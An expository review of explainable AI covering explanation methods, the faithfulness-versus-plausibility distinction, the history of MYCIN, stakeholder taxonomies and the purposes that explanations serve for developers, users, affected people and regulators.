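# Who AI explanations are for and what they are for

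## What is an AI explanation, and why would people working with AI need one?

An AI explanation is information meant to help a person understand why an AI system produced an output, or how the system behaves in general. A bank that refuses a loan based on an AI system's recommendation may tell the applicant which entries on the form counted against them. Software that helps a doctor read an X-ray may outline a suspicious patch of lung in colour. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops and tests such explanations.

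Most AI systems now in use contain a machine-learning model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. To build one for loans, a bank collects past applications and a record of who repaid. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions closely match the record. Nobody writes down a rule such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments". If the model follows such a rule, the rule is spread across the parameters, and the people who built the model may not know it is there.

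How hard a model is to read depends on its size and form. A decision tree with six yes-or-no questions fits on an index card. A random forest combines the answers of hundreds of trees, and a person could follow any one of them but not all of them at once. A deep neural network passes the input through many layers of weighted sums, and the numbers inside have no labels. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) saw no prospect of reading a network's activity, neuron by neuron, as a chain of reasoning, and thought full transparency realistic only for small models, such as shallow trees and short sets of rules. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, look for structure in a network's numbers that people can recognise. Most explanations that users see are produced by simpler methods.

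### The main kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, so the scores are shown as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Preece and colleagues show one for a traffic camera image, with red patches over the regions that contributed most to the label "congested".

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For example, a hypothetical credit model has two inputs, income and debt. It predicts the average score of 50 when given neither input, 60 when given only an applicant's income, 40 when given only the debt, and 35 when given both. Income therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and subtracts 5 if it comes second, for an average of +2.5. Debt subtracts 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it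 comes second, for an average of −17.5. The two averages sum to −15, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. With twenty inputs, the same calculation requires about a million combinations, so software usually estimates the result from a random sample. Two runs on the same applicant can then identify different features as important. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses credit scoring to illustrate this and several other defects.

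A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, an applicant would have got the loan if their income had been above $3,000. This kind of explanation is short, and the applicant can act on it. But many counterfactuals are usually true at once, so somebody has to choose which to give. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant to earn more, stay in the job ten years longer and borrow less, but withholds another true counterfactual, that the same application would have succeeded if it had come from a man.

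*Similar examples* explain a case by comparing it with others, as a colleague might pull out an old file and say that this case looks like that one. For the traffic camera, Preece and colleagues set the new image between two training images, one that the model rated slightly less congested and one slightly more. A *readable model* needs no separate explanation because a person can follow the model itself, as with a one-page checklist for deciding which patients to see first. An *account in words* is a sentence or paragraph of reasons, like the answer a chatbot gives when a user asks why it recommended one hotel over another.

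Any of these can be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, such as this refusal, and a global one covers the model's behaviour across all cases, such as the weight it generally gives to debt. A checklist is readable by design, but the other kinds are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training. Martens and colleagues find some irony in using one complicated algorithm to explain another. LIME, another popular attribution method, fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour near a single case and reports on the simple model. Its heat maps look just like those that other methods derive from the network's internal activity, so the difference is easy to miss.

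Even a perfectly accurate explanation of why a system refused an applicant may tell them little about why they are a bad risk, because a model can predict well from factors that only correlate with the real causes. No explanation technique can solve this, since such techniques describe only how the model works.

### Faithful and plausible

A post hoc explanation comes from outside the model, so it can be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that people tend to confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

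Either can occur without the other. In one of the credit examples from Martens and colleagues, the explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use. An applicant would probably believe it, because it sounds like something a bank would care about, and might stay in a dull job for two more years without improving their chances of getting credit. Conversely, suppose the traffic camera's heat map highlighted the sky instead of the cars. That would look absurd, but it may be accurate if most of the congested training pictures were taken at rush hour under a low sun. A developer would want to see that map, but ordinary users might lose confidence in the system, an effect that Preece and colleagues expect from maps that highlight nothing meaningful.

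Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, at least where legal consequences depend on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. If developers build a system to convince people, the system's goal differs from those people's goal, because an explanation can convince them whether or not the model was right.

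Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask people, or compare the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked. They have no such reference for faithfulness, so they use proxies, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models. Both the thesis and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) treat the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. The 2024 paper adds that most evaluations of language models' explanations of themselves concentrate on plausibility. A good score may therefore mean only that people find the explanation plausible.

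### The argument from cooperation

The usual argument for why people who work with an AI system need explanations comes from research on teams of people and machines, and is roughly as follows.

1. When a person and an AI system share a task, what each should do depends on what the other does.
2. To manage that dependence, the person must be able to see what the system is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it.
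3. An opaque system blocks all three.
4. Explanations restore them.
5. Once they are back, the person and the system do the job better together.

The requirements in the second step are older than the current interest in explanation. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named two of them, observability and directability. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) added that partners must be able to predict each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned all three into requirements for designers of robots. It defines observability as showing others the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when planning their own.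 Directability means being able to direct others and take direction from them, which includes well-timed warnings as well as commands. Because too much information can do as much harm as too little, Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for only enough of each to support the work at hand.

The evidence for these requirements comes largely from breakdowns. Klein and colleagues describe airline pilots who did not know what their flight computers were doing, why, or what they would do next. Automation can also silently compensate for ice on one wing until it can correct no further, then hand control of a badly unbalanced aircraft to a crew unaware of the problem. Johnson and colleagues draw on a field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert and could not tell why it had made certain decisions. They class this as a failure of predictability. Explanation matters here because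 someone who knows why the robot turned left has a better chance of guessing what it will do at the next rock.

These cases make it plausible that shared work creates such needs, though the needs differ with the work. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, found that studies use the word "team" for quite different arrangements. In some, an AI gives private advice to one person who makes the final decision, such as a loan officer with a score on the screen. These studies support claims about that person's trust and decisions. In others, the AI contributes to a group that has to coordinate, as when a firefighter works with a robot, and these studies support claims about coordination. A finding about one arrangement may not hold for the other.

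The third step, that opacity blocks everything, is too strong, because a person can often see what a system is doing without knowing how it works inside. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates display transparency, a real-time view of the system's actions, from explainability, which looks backward at the reasons for them. The committee believes that people making decisions under time pressure will rely mainly on the display, and that explanations will mostly help them build a better mental picture of the system for next time. On that view, observability depends mostly on a good display. Directability also requires a working control, such as an override button. An explanation may help a user notice when to intervene, but it cannot replace that control.

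Prediction does not always require explanation. Johnson and colleagues illustrate interdependence with a blind person and a guide dog, a partnership that works very well although the dog explains nothing. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues from similar cases that people could learn to work with opaque machines, just as handlers work with animals that are neither transparent nor fully predictable, because long familiarity gives them a feel for when the animal may misbehave. The paper says explanations might help a handler who already knows the system but might also give the handler a false sense of security, and it leaves the question to experiments with real teams. But familiarity takes time to acquire, and it becomes outdated if the system changes, which the National Academies expect of systems that keep learning.

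Whether explanations restore what people lose when a system is opaque is an empirical question, and whether people and AI then work better together is a separate one. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) tests them in separate experiments with human subjects, one on whether explanations of a robot's behaviour improve people's awareness of the situation and the other on whether they improve the team's performance. People could gain that awareness and still do worse, for example by reading an explanation when there was no time to read. An unfaithful explanation would be worse still, because people would base their predictions on a false account of the system. The National Academies note that explanations can raise trust even when they tell people nothing new, so a user's feeling of having understood is poor evidence that the explanation worked.

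This argument is often repeated but has had little testing. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) endorses the reasoning from observability, predictability and directability, but finds no solid empirical account of what an AI teammate should disclose. Verhagen also cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies examine whether explanations work for the people who receive them.

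### Two reasons from the age of expert systems

The demand for explanations is older than the opaque models. In the 1970s and early 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The best documented is MYCIN, developed at Stanford to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, written by MYCIN's builders, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command, RULE, that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the group saw that showing doctors the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions, so they wrote a translator.

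The RULE command later became WHY, and the group added another command, HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program states that its current goal is to determine the organism's category, lists three facts already established, and prints the rule that makes the question relevant. A second WHY brings up the next higher goal, which is to identify the organism. When the doctor uses HOW to check the source of a laboratory stain result, the program replies that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

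MYCIN's explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they displayed the rules the program was using. But those rules did not contain the medical reasons why a conclusion followed from its premises, so a student could learn a rule without learning why to believe it.

Doctors said they wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis second lowest, at −0.45. The survey could not show whether explanations would improve their decisions. More than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they may have been unusually interested in how such programs work.

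Builders thus wanted the printout to test the system, and doctors wanted the same printout to decide whether to trust it, but it suited neither group especially well. Preece and colleagues recount that developers often found the traces of expert systems too complicated to interpret, and that users understood little of them because the program's way of reasoning was unfamiliar to specialists in the subject. Researchers began to rebuild the knowledge bases so that the reasoning would look more familiar to experts, but by then the boom in expert systems was nearly over and the work had little influence.

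## Who asks for explanations?

MYCIN had two audiences, the people who built it and the doctors it advised. An AI system that helps a bank decide on loans has more. Counter staff read its score, managers decide what to offer for each score, applicants are affected by the result, and a regulator may ask about it years later. Researchers have drawn up many lists of such people. The lists overlap a good deal, but some sort people by role and others by motive or by what they already know, and the choice affects who gets a useful explanation.

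### Six roles and four communities

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people by their role in relation to an AI system. *Creators* build or own the system. *Operators* give it inputs and read its outputs. *Executors* make decisions informed by those outputs, and *decision-subjects* are affected by those decisions. *Data-subjects* are the people whose personal data was used to train the system. *Examiners* audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is an operator, executor and decision-subject at once. In a loan application, the roles are divided among more people. The employee who talks to the applicant is only an operator, because senior staff have already decided what follows from each score.

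Tomsett and colleagues found it harder to identify the executor in medicine. A doctor who uses a system to help choose treatment options is accountable for them to the medical authorities, so the doctor seems to be the executor. But the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child, decides whether to go ahead and is therefore an executor too. The researchers debated this among themselves and listed both.

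People in different roles want different things from an explanation. Creators want to improve the system, and operators want to be sure they are asking it the right question. Executors want to decide well, but people may disagree about what a good decision is. For example, one terminally ill patient may want to live longer while another wants to be more comfortable. A decision-subject may just be curious, or may want to challenge the decision or get a better one next time. Data-subjects never see an output unless they also hold another role, so explaining one doesn't help them. They may want to know what would happen if they asked the company to delete their records. A model that compares each new case directly with stored cases would change as soon as the records were deleted, but a neural network would stay the same until somebody retrained it.

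Examiners investigating a decision from two years ago need the explanation that the system gave then, or an identical one. A model that keeps learning may no longer be able to produce it. SHAP scores can also vary between runs even when the model hasn't changed, so it is safest to store explanations along with decisions.

Preece and colleagues, including Tomsett and Braines, group people by motive instead, into four communities. Developers want a product that works. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that systems are fair and that someone is accountable for them. Users want to know whether to act on an output, or how to justify having done so. The first three communities write nearly all the literature on explanation.

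Preece and colleagues connect the communities to a distinction in software engineering. *Verification* checks that a team built the system right, and *validation* checks that it built the right system. A loan model that predicts repayment as accurately as its specification requires passes verification. It may still fail validation if the bank's old records reflect the prejudices of the people who made the loans, which nothing inside the model would reveal. Developers and theorists lean towards verification, so they want to see a system's inner workings. Users and ethicists lean towards validation and care more about what the system does, for which a post hoc explanation is often enough. Preece and colleagues admit that this is a rough generalisation.

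The two schemes fit the four audiences of developers, users, affected people and auditors as follows.

| Audience | Roles in Tomsett and colleagues | Communities in Preece and colleagues | In a loan decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Creators | Developers, theorists | The bank's data scientists or an outside supplier |
| Users | Operators, executors | Users | Counter staff and senior lending staff |
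| Affected people | Decision-subjects and, loosely, data-subjects | Users or ethicists | The applicant; past applicants whose records trained the model |
| Auditors | Examiners | Mainly ethicists | The financial regulator or an ombudsman |

The third row fits worst, because nobody is making a decision about the data-subjects, so they count as affected people only in a loose sense. Preece and colleagues class an insurer's clients as users, along with its director and the employees who operate its software. They allow, though, that people who feel powerless over a decision may belong with the ethicists. It seems better to keep clients and employees apart, because an employee who doubts a score can correct an entry and run the system again, while a client usually has to ask the employee to do it.

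Other lists divide the groups further. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes the list in IEEE P7001, an engineering standard for transparency. That list splits auditors into safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses, and it adds bystanders, who have no role in Tomsett's scheme. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists developers, validators, operators and subjects, and matches each with a format: numbers for developers, quick visual displays for clinicians, and plain language or counterfactuals for subjects. It also warns that people within a group differ. A senior developer may understand low-level metrics that mean little to a new colleague.

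### What people know and what they need

The main objection to such lists is similar to that warning. A role describes what someone does, but designers also use it to infer what that person knows and wants. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that this inference is often wrong. Creators are assumed to know machine learning and therefore to need debugging tools, but an auditor who knows little machine learning may want the same detail. A doctor and a patient can both be executors, yet an explanation that suits one may be useless to the other because only the doctor has medical training. Ranking people from novice to expert does not help much either, because such scales leave out what people have learned from experience rather than study.

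Suresh and colleagues instead propose a grid of three kinds of knowledge and three areas each can concern. *Formal* knowledge comes from textbooks and courses. *Instrumental* knowledge is knowing how to use tools and apply theory. *Personal* knowledge comes from experience, is hard to write down, and includes a person's values. The three areas are machine learning, the subject of the data, and the *milieu*, meaning the physical and social surroundings of the people who use the system or are affected by its results. A person may know a lot in one of the nine cells and nothing in another.

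A doctor using a hypothetical system that estimates stroke risk has formal knowledge of medicine, instrumental knowledge from years of reading scans, and personal knowledge from patients who looked well but were not. The doctor may never have studied machine learning but probably knows something about using it. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians drew on their experience with other medical technology and expected the AI's output to be imperfect. The doctor also knows the milieu, including how little time anyone has on a night shift.

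The patient may have no formal medical knowledge, but they know their own symptoms, which is personal knowledge of the subject, and how a new treatment would affect their working week, which is knowledge of the milieu. A patient who is a statistician may also understand the model better than the doctor does. "Non-expert" is therefore a poor description of the patient. An explanation in clinical terms would serve the doctor, but the patient might get more from one that connects the estimate to things they have noticed and helps them spot errors in the hospital's records.

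Suresh and colleagues classify needs separately, on three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including fixing a model, justifying an action and contesting a decision. The bottom level has immediate tasks, such as checking whether one prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination helps an applicant contest a loan refusal and helps a loan officer decide whether to follow the system. People in different roles can also share an objective, since a lawyer or an activist may contest a decision about somebody else.

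When Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers with this scheme, debugging and justifying actions each came up in 21, though some papers may count towards both. Contesting a decision came up in 7, and understanding how a system uses one's data in 6. Papers on these last two objectives mostly argued for them on legal grounds and did not build anything to meet them. Suresh and colleagues also observe that many explanation methods have no stated audience, and that these tend to be easiest for model builders to understand. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, that researchers say who a result is for and what decision it should support.

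The coding exercise shows that the grid can describe what researchers write about. Suresh and colleagues did not test whether designers who use it produce better explanations, but there is some evidence that knowledge matters as much as they suppose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) attributes many of the contradictions between user studies to differences in participants' knowledge. It cites one study that compared specialists with crowd workers directly, and notes that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which 36 people assessed software that builds models automatically. The machine-learning experts concentrated on the processing steps and their intermediate results, while specialists in the subject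 preferred a simple model that imitated the whole system.

### What professionals said when asked

Most of these lists rest on their authors' judgement about what people need. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, instead interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, including former military staff, government scientists and consultants. The interviews averaged 23 minutes. All but two participants had worked in more than one role. For example, a developer might also train users, or a user might write some code. Some participants answered partly from their past experience as users.

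Only about half the participants wanted explanations, and better ones than they were getting, although the researchers had expected everyone to. Some said they didn't need to know how a system worked, and one had never totally understood a system but had worked with it long enough to trust it. Others wanted a lot of technical detail, including people whom a designer would have classed as users and given a simple explanation.

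Many participants wanted to know how a system "fails and misleads". They asked for *edge cases*, the unusual situations in which a system nears the limits of its training data. More participants asked about the data than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know where the data came from, what biases it had, and whether it resembled the data the system was now receiving. They were less interested in local explanations, which most explanation software produces, than in global ones.

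They also preferred finding out for themselves. One participant, who had to present results to a commander, disliked having to say "I do not really know how this answer came out", and so changed one input at a time to see the effect, or redid the analysis by hand and compared the answers. The same participant found it more useful to sit beside the developers and ask them basic questions than to deal with the salespeople. Winikoff and colleagues took up this finding by including access to developers in their scoresheet for judging how explainable a system is.

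Hoffman and colleagues conclude that roles shift too much for a designer to assign one kind of explanation to each group. People in different roles also sometimes need the same thing; users and policy analysts, for example, may both need to know about edge cases. The interviews are good evidence against a rigid list of explanations for each role, but the eighteen participants were a narrow group. All had postgraduate degrees, sixteen were men, and the researchers found them through professional contacts. None took part as a refused applicant or a patient, and people in those positions can rarely experiment with the system or sit down with its developer. Like the survey of physicians in MYCIN's day, the interviews also record only what people said they wanted.

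### Can one explanation serve everyone?

If people move between roles, separate explanations for separate groups may be the wrong design. But it is hard to make one explanation suit everyone. Martens and colleagues point out that detail useful to developers may overwhelm users, while a version simple enough for users may not satisfy a regulator.

Preece and colleagues suggest a single explanation with three layers, from which each person takes what they need. The first layer, *traceability*, ties the explanation to the model's internal states and is mainly for developers and theorists. The second, *justification*, links inputs to the output in terms that people recognise, and is for developers and users. The third, *assurance*, refers to the policies the system is supposed to respect and gives users and ethicists reason to be confident in its general behaviour.

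Their example is a camera system that monitors wildlife and has labelled a picture "gorilla". The traceability layer is a saliency map of the picture. The justification layer names the highlighted parts, so a reader can check whether the system responded to features of a gorilla rather than, say, the foliage behind it. The assurance layer shows pictures of people that the system did not label "gorilla". Each layer builds on the one below, which is meant to keep the reassuring top layer based on what the model did.

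The design is attractive, but Preece and colleagues only sketched it. Any fault in the first layer would carry over into the layers above, and Preece and colleagues concede that many methods for making saliency maps are unstable or unreliable. A few correctly labelled pictures of people are also weak evidence that the next thousand will be labelled correctly.

Another approach is to keep the evidence fixed and rewrite it for each reader, which language models have made easy. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues built XstrAI to do this (*Who Are You Explaining To?*, 2026). They trained random forests on two public medical datasets, one for diabetes and one for stroke, and computed SHAP scores for the predictions. Each case had one file, the same for every reader, containing the prediction, the patient's measurements and the scores. Three language-model agents worked from this file. One planned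 what to stress for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist, another wrote the text, and a third checked it and could send it back up to twice. In one stroke case, the checker rejected the version for a patient because it gave hypertension and gender as reasons for a positive prediction when both had counted against it.

Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with eleven simpler configurations, some of which used a single prompt that described the intended reader. Three other language models acted as judges, and they matched each of the three versions of a case to its intended reader. When they ranked all the systems' texts, XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients. It came third for data scientists, behind two single-prompt versions, probably because data scientists want all the numbers and a plain prompt supplies them. The judges agreed well about the texts for patients and data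 scientists but poorly about those for clinicians, so XstrAI's wide lead with clinicians is less certain than it looks.

In a small test with people, five clinicians, five data scientists and five lay people standing in for patients each read six XstrAI texts written for their group. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave 4.7 for understanding the factors behind the prediction and 4.1 for increased trust. The lay readers gave 4.2 and 3.0. No group saw competing texts for comparison, and nobody tested their understanding, so the ratings show little more than that readers found the texts clear.

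The judges' perfect matching is also a poor guide to what people would notice. In a construction case study from *Mind the Prompt* (2026), human readers had to say whether an explanation was meant for an AI expert, a domain expert or a non-expert. They were right 49.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did much worse than XstrAI's judges, although the two studies used different texts and the judges had the advantage of seeing three versions side by side.

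The versions for patients changed evidence that was supposed to stay fixed. Musicco and colleagues had a language model extract the claims from each text and compared them with the file. Versions for clinicians and data scientists gave the correct direction of each factor's effect every time, but versions for patients did so only 70% of the time. The patient versions also intentionally left out the measurements, and they changed the order of the factors. Factors a patient can change, such as body mass index, moved up by an average of 0.6 places, while those like age moved down by 0.3.

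Musicco and colleagues defend the new order because it directs patients to what they can change. That is reasonable if the text makes clear that this order differs from the model's ranking. Otherwise a patient may believe that weight mattered more to the prediction than age when it mattered less. The errors of direction are harder to excuse. Vague wording may account for some of them, but patient versions from a single prompt scored 99% on the same measure. Despite the softer wording, the XstrAI patient texts still required about twelve years of schooling by a standard readability formula.

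*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests a way to limit such damage. It starts with a developer and a regulator who disagree about whether a feature-attribution plot explains anything, because they have different questions. It proposes a single record that answers each question separately, bases every answer on the same decision, and marks where the answers diverge. A patient could then see that the clinician's version puts age first. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) goes further and proposes software that adjusts an explanation as the reader asks questions. This would suit Hoffman's participants, but the paper presents it as a vision and does not test it.

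### Where audiences' interests conflict

All these designs work best if everyone may see the same evidence, but often somebody has a reason to withhold it. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry that applicants who understand the model will game it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counterfactuals for affected people but lists as a drawback that they reveal how to game the system. The counterfactual about an income of $3,000, for example, helps an applicant who is willing to lie about their pay as much as one who can earn more. It also reveals the bank's threshold, which Martens and colleagues count as proprietary information. They describe a card company that explains why it flagged a payment, for instance because the amount was suspiciously round. The explanation tells honest customers why their card stopped working, but it also shows fraudsters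 that they should avoid round amounts.

Affected people's interests conflict when an explanation for one reveals private information about another. If a system explains a decision by showing similar cases, an applicant may see somebody else's file. Martens and colleagues also imagine a hospital technician who repeatedly asks a diagnostic system to explain the same anonymous case. Each answer mentions different features. The technician combines them with publicly known facts, recognises the patient as a colleague, and learns that the colleague carries a high-risk genetic condition.

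Tomsett and colleagues would deal with this by giving each role its own level of access. Some roles would not get explanations by similar examples, and only creators would see the system's inner workings in full. The layers that Preece and colleagues propose could have similar restrictions. But the system's owner would decide who gets access to what, and the owner has interests too. In another case from Martens and colleagues, a carmaker responds to a crash of its self-driving car with explanations that may contain only true statements, but that blame the road and human error and leave out the car's delayed braking.

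Suresh and colleagues raise the same worry about a mortgage applicant from a redlined neighbourhood, one of the districts, often mostly Black, where American lenders used to refuse loans wholesale. A bank that tells this applicant to earn $3,000 more has given a correct explanation but left it to the applicant to change. Suresh and colleagues would prefer explanations that alert people to discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour by the system. But to show discrimination, the applicant would usually need to know how the bank treated other people, whose files are private. An auditor with a legal right to see the files could make the comparison without publishing them, but the applicant would have to rely on the auditor's findings.

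## What purposes do explanations serve?

A purpose is what someone wants to do with an explanation, such as repair a model, decide whether to follow its advice, or appeal a decision. Researchers also call purposes goals, motivations or *desiderata* (things desired). Their lists of purposes grew from five entries in 2016 to twenty-nine in 2021. The later lists are more comprehensive, but the first two give a better account of why people want explanations.

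### Why people ask

Developers normally judge a model by how often its predictions are right on examples held back from training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reasoned that people wouldn't ask for explanations if this figure covered everything they cared about. For example, an employer who uses an algorithm to choose staff wants it to pick productive people, and also to act ethically and legally. Ethics and legality are harder than productivity to turn into a number that a training procedure can maximise.

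Lipton found five aims in the literature. The most common word was *trust*, which is ambiguous. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, an accuracy test is enough without an explanation. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they would err too, but they may always need to supervise one that errs on cases they find easy.

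*Causality* is the hope of finding clues to causes, as when a simple statistical model links thalidomide with birth defects and gives scientists a hypothesis to test. *Transferability* concerns whether a model will still work when conditions change. Lipton cites a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the care that kept them alive. *Informativeness* is whether people learn something they can use in their own decisions. A doctoral student who asks an adviser where to send a paper learns little if the adviser only names a conference. The fifth aim is *fair and ethical decision-making*. A model that predicts reoffending may be accurate overall and still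 discriminate by race.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned this observation into the general rule that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. They call this condition *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers who are uncertain where a missile is can calculate a margin of error and reason with it, but they cannot do this for a requirement they forgot to write down.

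An explanation gives a person a chance to notice what a system's specification missed, in ethics and in other areas. Scientists cannot define in advance the knowledge they hope to gain. The makers of a self-driving car cannot list every situation in which it might fail. A clinic may train a system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the pills. Even two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that somebody has to settle case by case.

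Doshi-Velez and Kim call interpretability a "popular fallback" for criteria that nobody can completely quantify, so people need explanations less as they get better at saying what they want. They point out that research on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formal definitions, with no need for interpretability. A lender who defines fairness as equal refusal rates for men and women, for example, can check for it by comparing those rates. Much of the later literature gives interpretability a larger role.

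Both papers mostly describe properties that a model ought to have. Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a survey of the field, listed four things that people do with explanations instead:

- *justify* a decision, which includes complying with a legal right to an explanation;
- *control* a system by finding and correcting its mistakes;
- *improve* a model by learning why it produced an output;
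- *discover* something new from the patterns the model has learned.

Many later authors borrowed these four purposes, often with changes. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter in a textbook on explanation methods, treats control as part of improvement, since both involve finding faults. Its author once entered a competition to predict water supply and found that the model relied most on snow in the surrounding mountains. Better snow data then helped improve the forecasts. The competition also required reports explaining the forecasts to officials who might have to restrict water use, so the project involved both improvement and justification. The chapter illustrates discovery with scientists who trained a model to predict almond yields. They wanted to know how fertiliser affected the yield, which they could not learn from predictions alone.

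In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) object that the four reasons leave out a common one, which is to check whether a model has some other desirable property, such as robustness or privacy protection. For example, clinicians want to see which inputs a model used so they can judge whether those were appropriate. Markus and colleagues add that such a check may reveal a problem but cannot guarantee that there is none.

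### Which purposes belong to which audience

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability as "the details and reasons a model gives to make its functioning clear" to a particular audience. So the same model can be explainable to one person and not to another. A statistician can read a regression formula directly, but someone without that training may need a chart of it.

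Their survey covered about 400 publications and matched nine goals with audiences. They kept Lipton's five, slightly renamed, and added confidence (chiefly in the model's stability), accessibility to non-experts, interactivity and privacy awareness. Informativeness was a goal in more than 100 of the papers, transferability in 50, trustworthiness in only nine and privacy awareness in one. Several authors had called trustworthiness the primary aim of explanation. Researchers' work thus differed a good deal from the reasons they usually gave for the field's importance.

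*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) has the longest list, with 29 purposes drawn from more than 100 publications. It assigns each purpose to one or more of five groups: users, developers, affected people, regulators and *deployers*. Deployers decide to bring a system into use, as a hospital manager does when buying diagnostic software. Where the publications did not say who held a purpose, Langer and colleagues assigned it by what they call common sense. They also suspect that some of the 29 are the same purpose under different names.

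The table lists some of these purposes alongside Adadi and Berrada's four reasons. Some of the questions in the last column come from *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which contrasts what a system's builders want to know with what concerns the people it makes decisions about.

| Audience | Main purposes among the 29 | Nearest of the four reasons | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Verification, debugging, accuracy, robustness | Improve, control | Is the system working as intended? Where does it fail? |
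| Users | Appropriate trust, usability, control, learning to use the system | Control | Should I follow this output? |
| Affected people | Fairness, ethics, informed consent | Justify | Am I being treated fairly? What could I do differently next time? |
| Deployers | Acceptance by users, legal compliance, safety | Justify | Will my staff use the system? Does it comply with the law? |
| Auditors and regulators | Accountability, trustworthiness, fairness | Justify | Who is responsible for a mistake? Does the system disadvantage any group? |

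Discovery has no row of its own. Langer and colleagues assign scientific insight to users, which fits a chemist looking for new drugs but hardly fits a loan officer. "Justify" has to cover three rows, and it fits affected people badly because someone who was refused a loan this year may want advice on getting it next year, which a justification of the refusal may not contain.

Affected people also have the fewest purposes on the list. They have three, apart from security, which Langer and colleagues assign to everyone, while users have thirteen and developers eight. The 29 purposes include neither contesting a decision nor getting a better one next time, although people mention both when researchers ask them. In group workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants wanted explanations so that they could spot errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and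 appeal. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one said. Another thought it would be frustrating to have a low credit score and no way to learn how to raise it. Langer and colleagues compiled their list from research papers, and Suresh and colleagues found that few papers in their own sample deal with contesting decisions.

### From a method to a purpose

Langer and colleagues also describe how an explanation should achieve a purpose. Their model is a chain:

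1. A *method*, such as SHAP, produces information.
2. The *information*, such as a score for each input, helps a person to understand the system.
3. The person's *understanding* of the system then affects whether the purpose is met.
4. If the *purpose* is still unmet, the person has reason to ask for more, and the process starts again.

Context affects how well people understand an explanation and what they can do with that understanding. A loan officer with a queue at the counter may not take in an explanation that would be clear enough in a quiet office.

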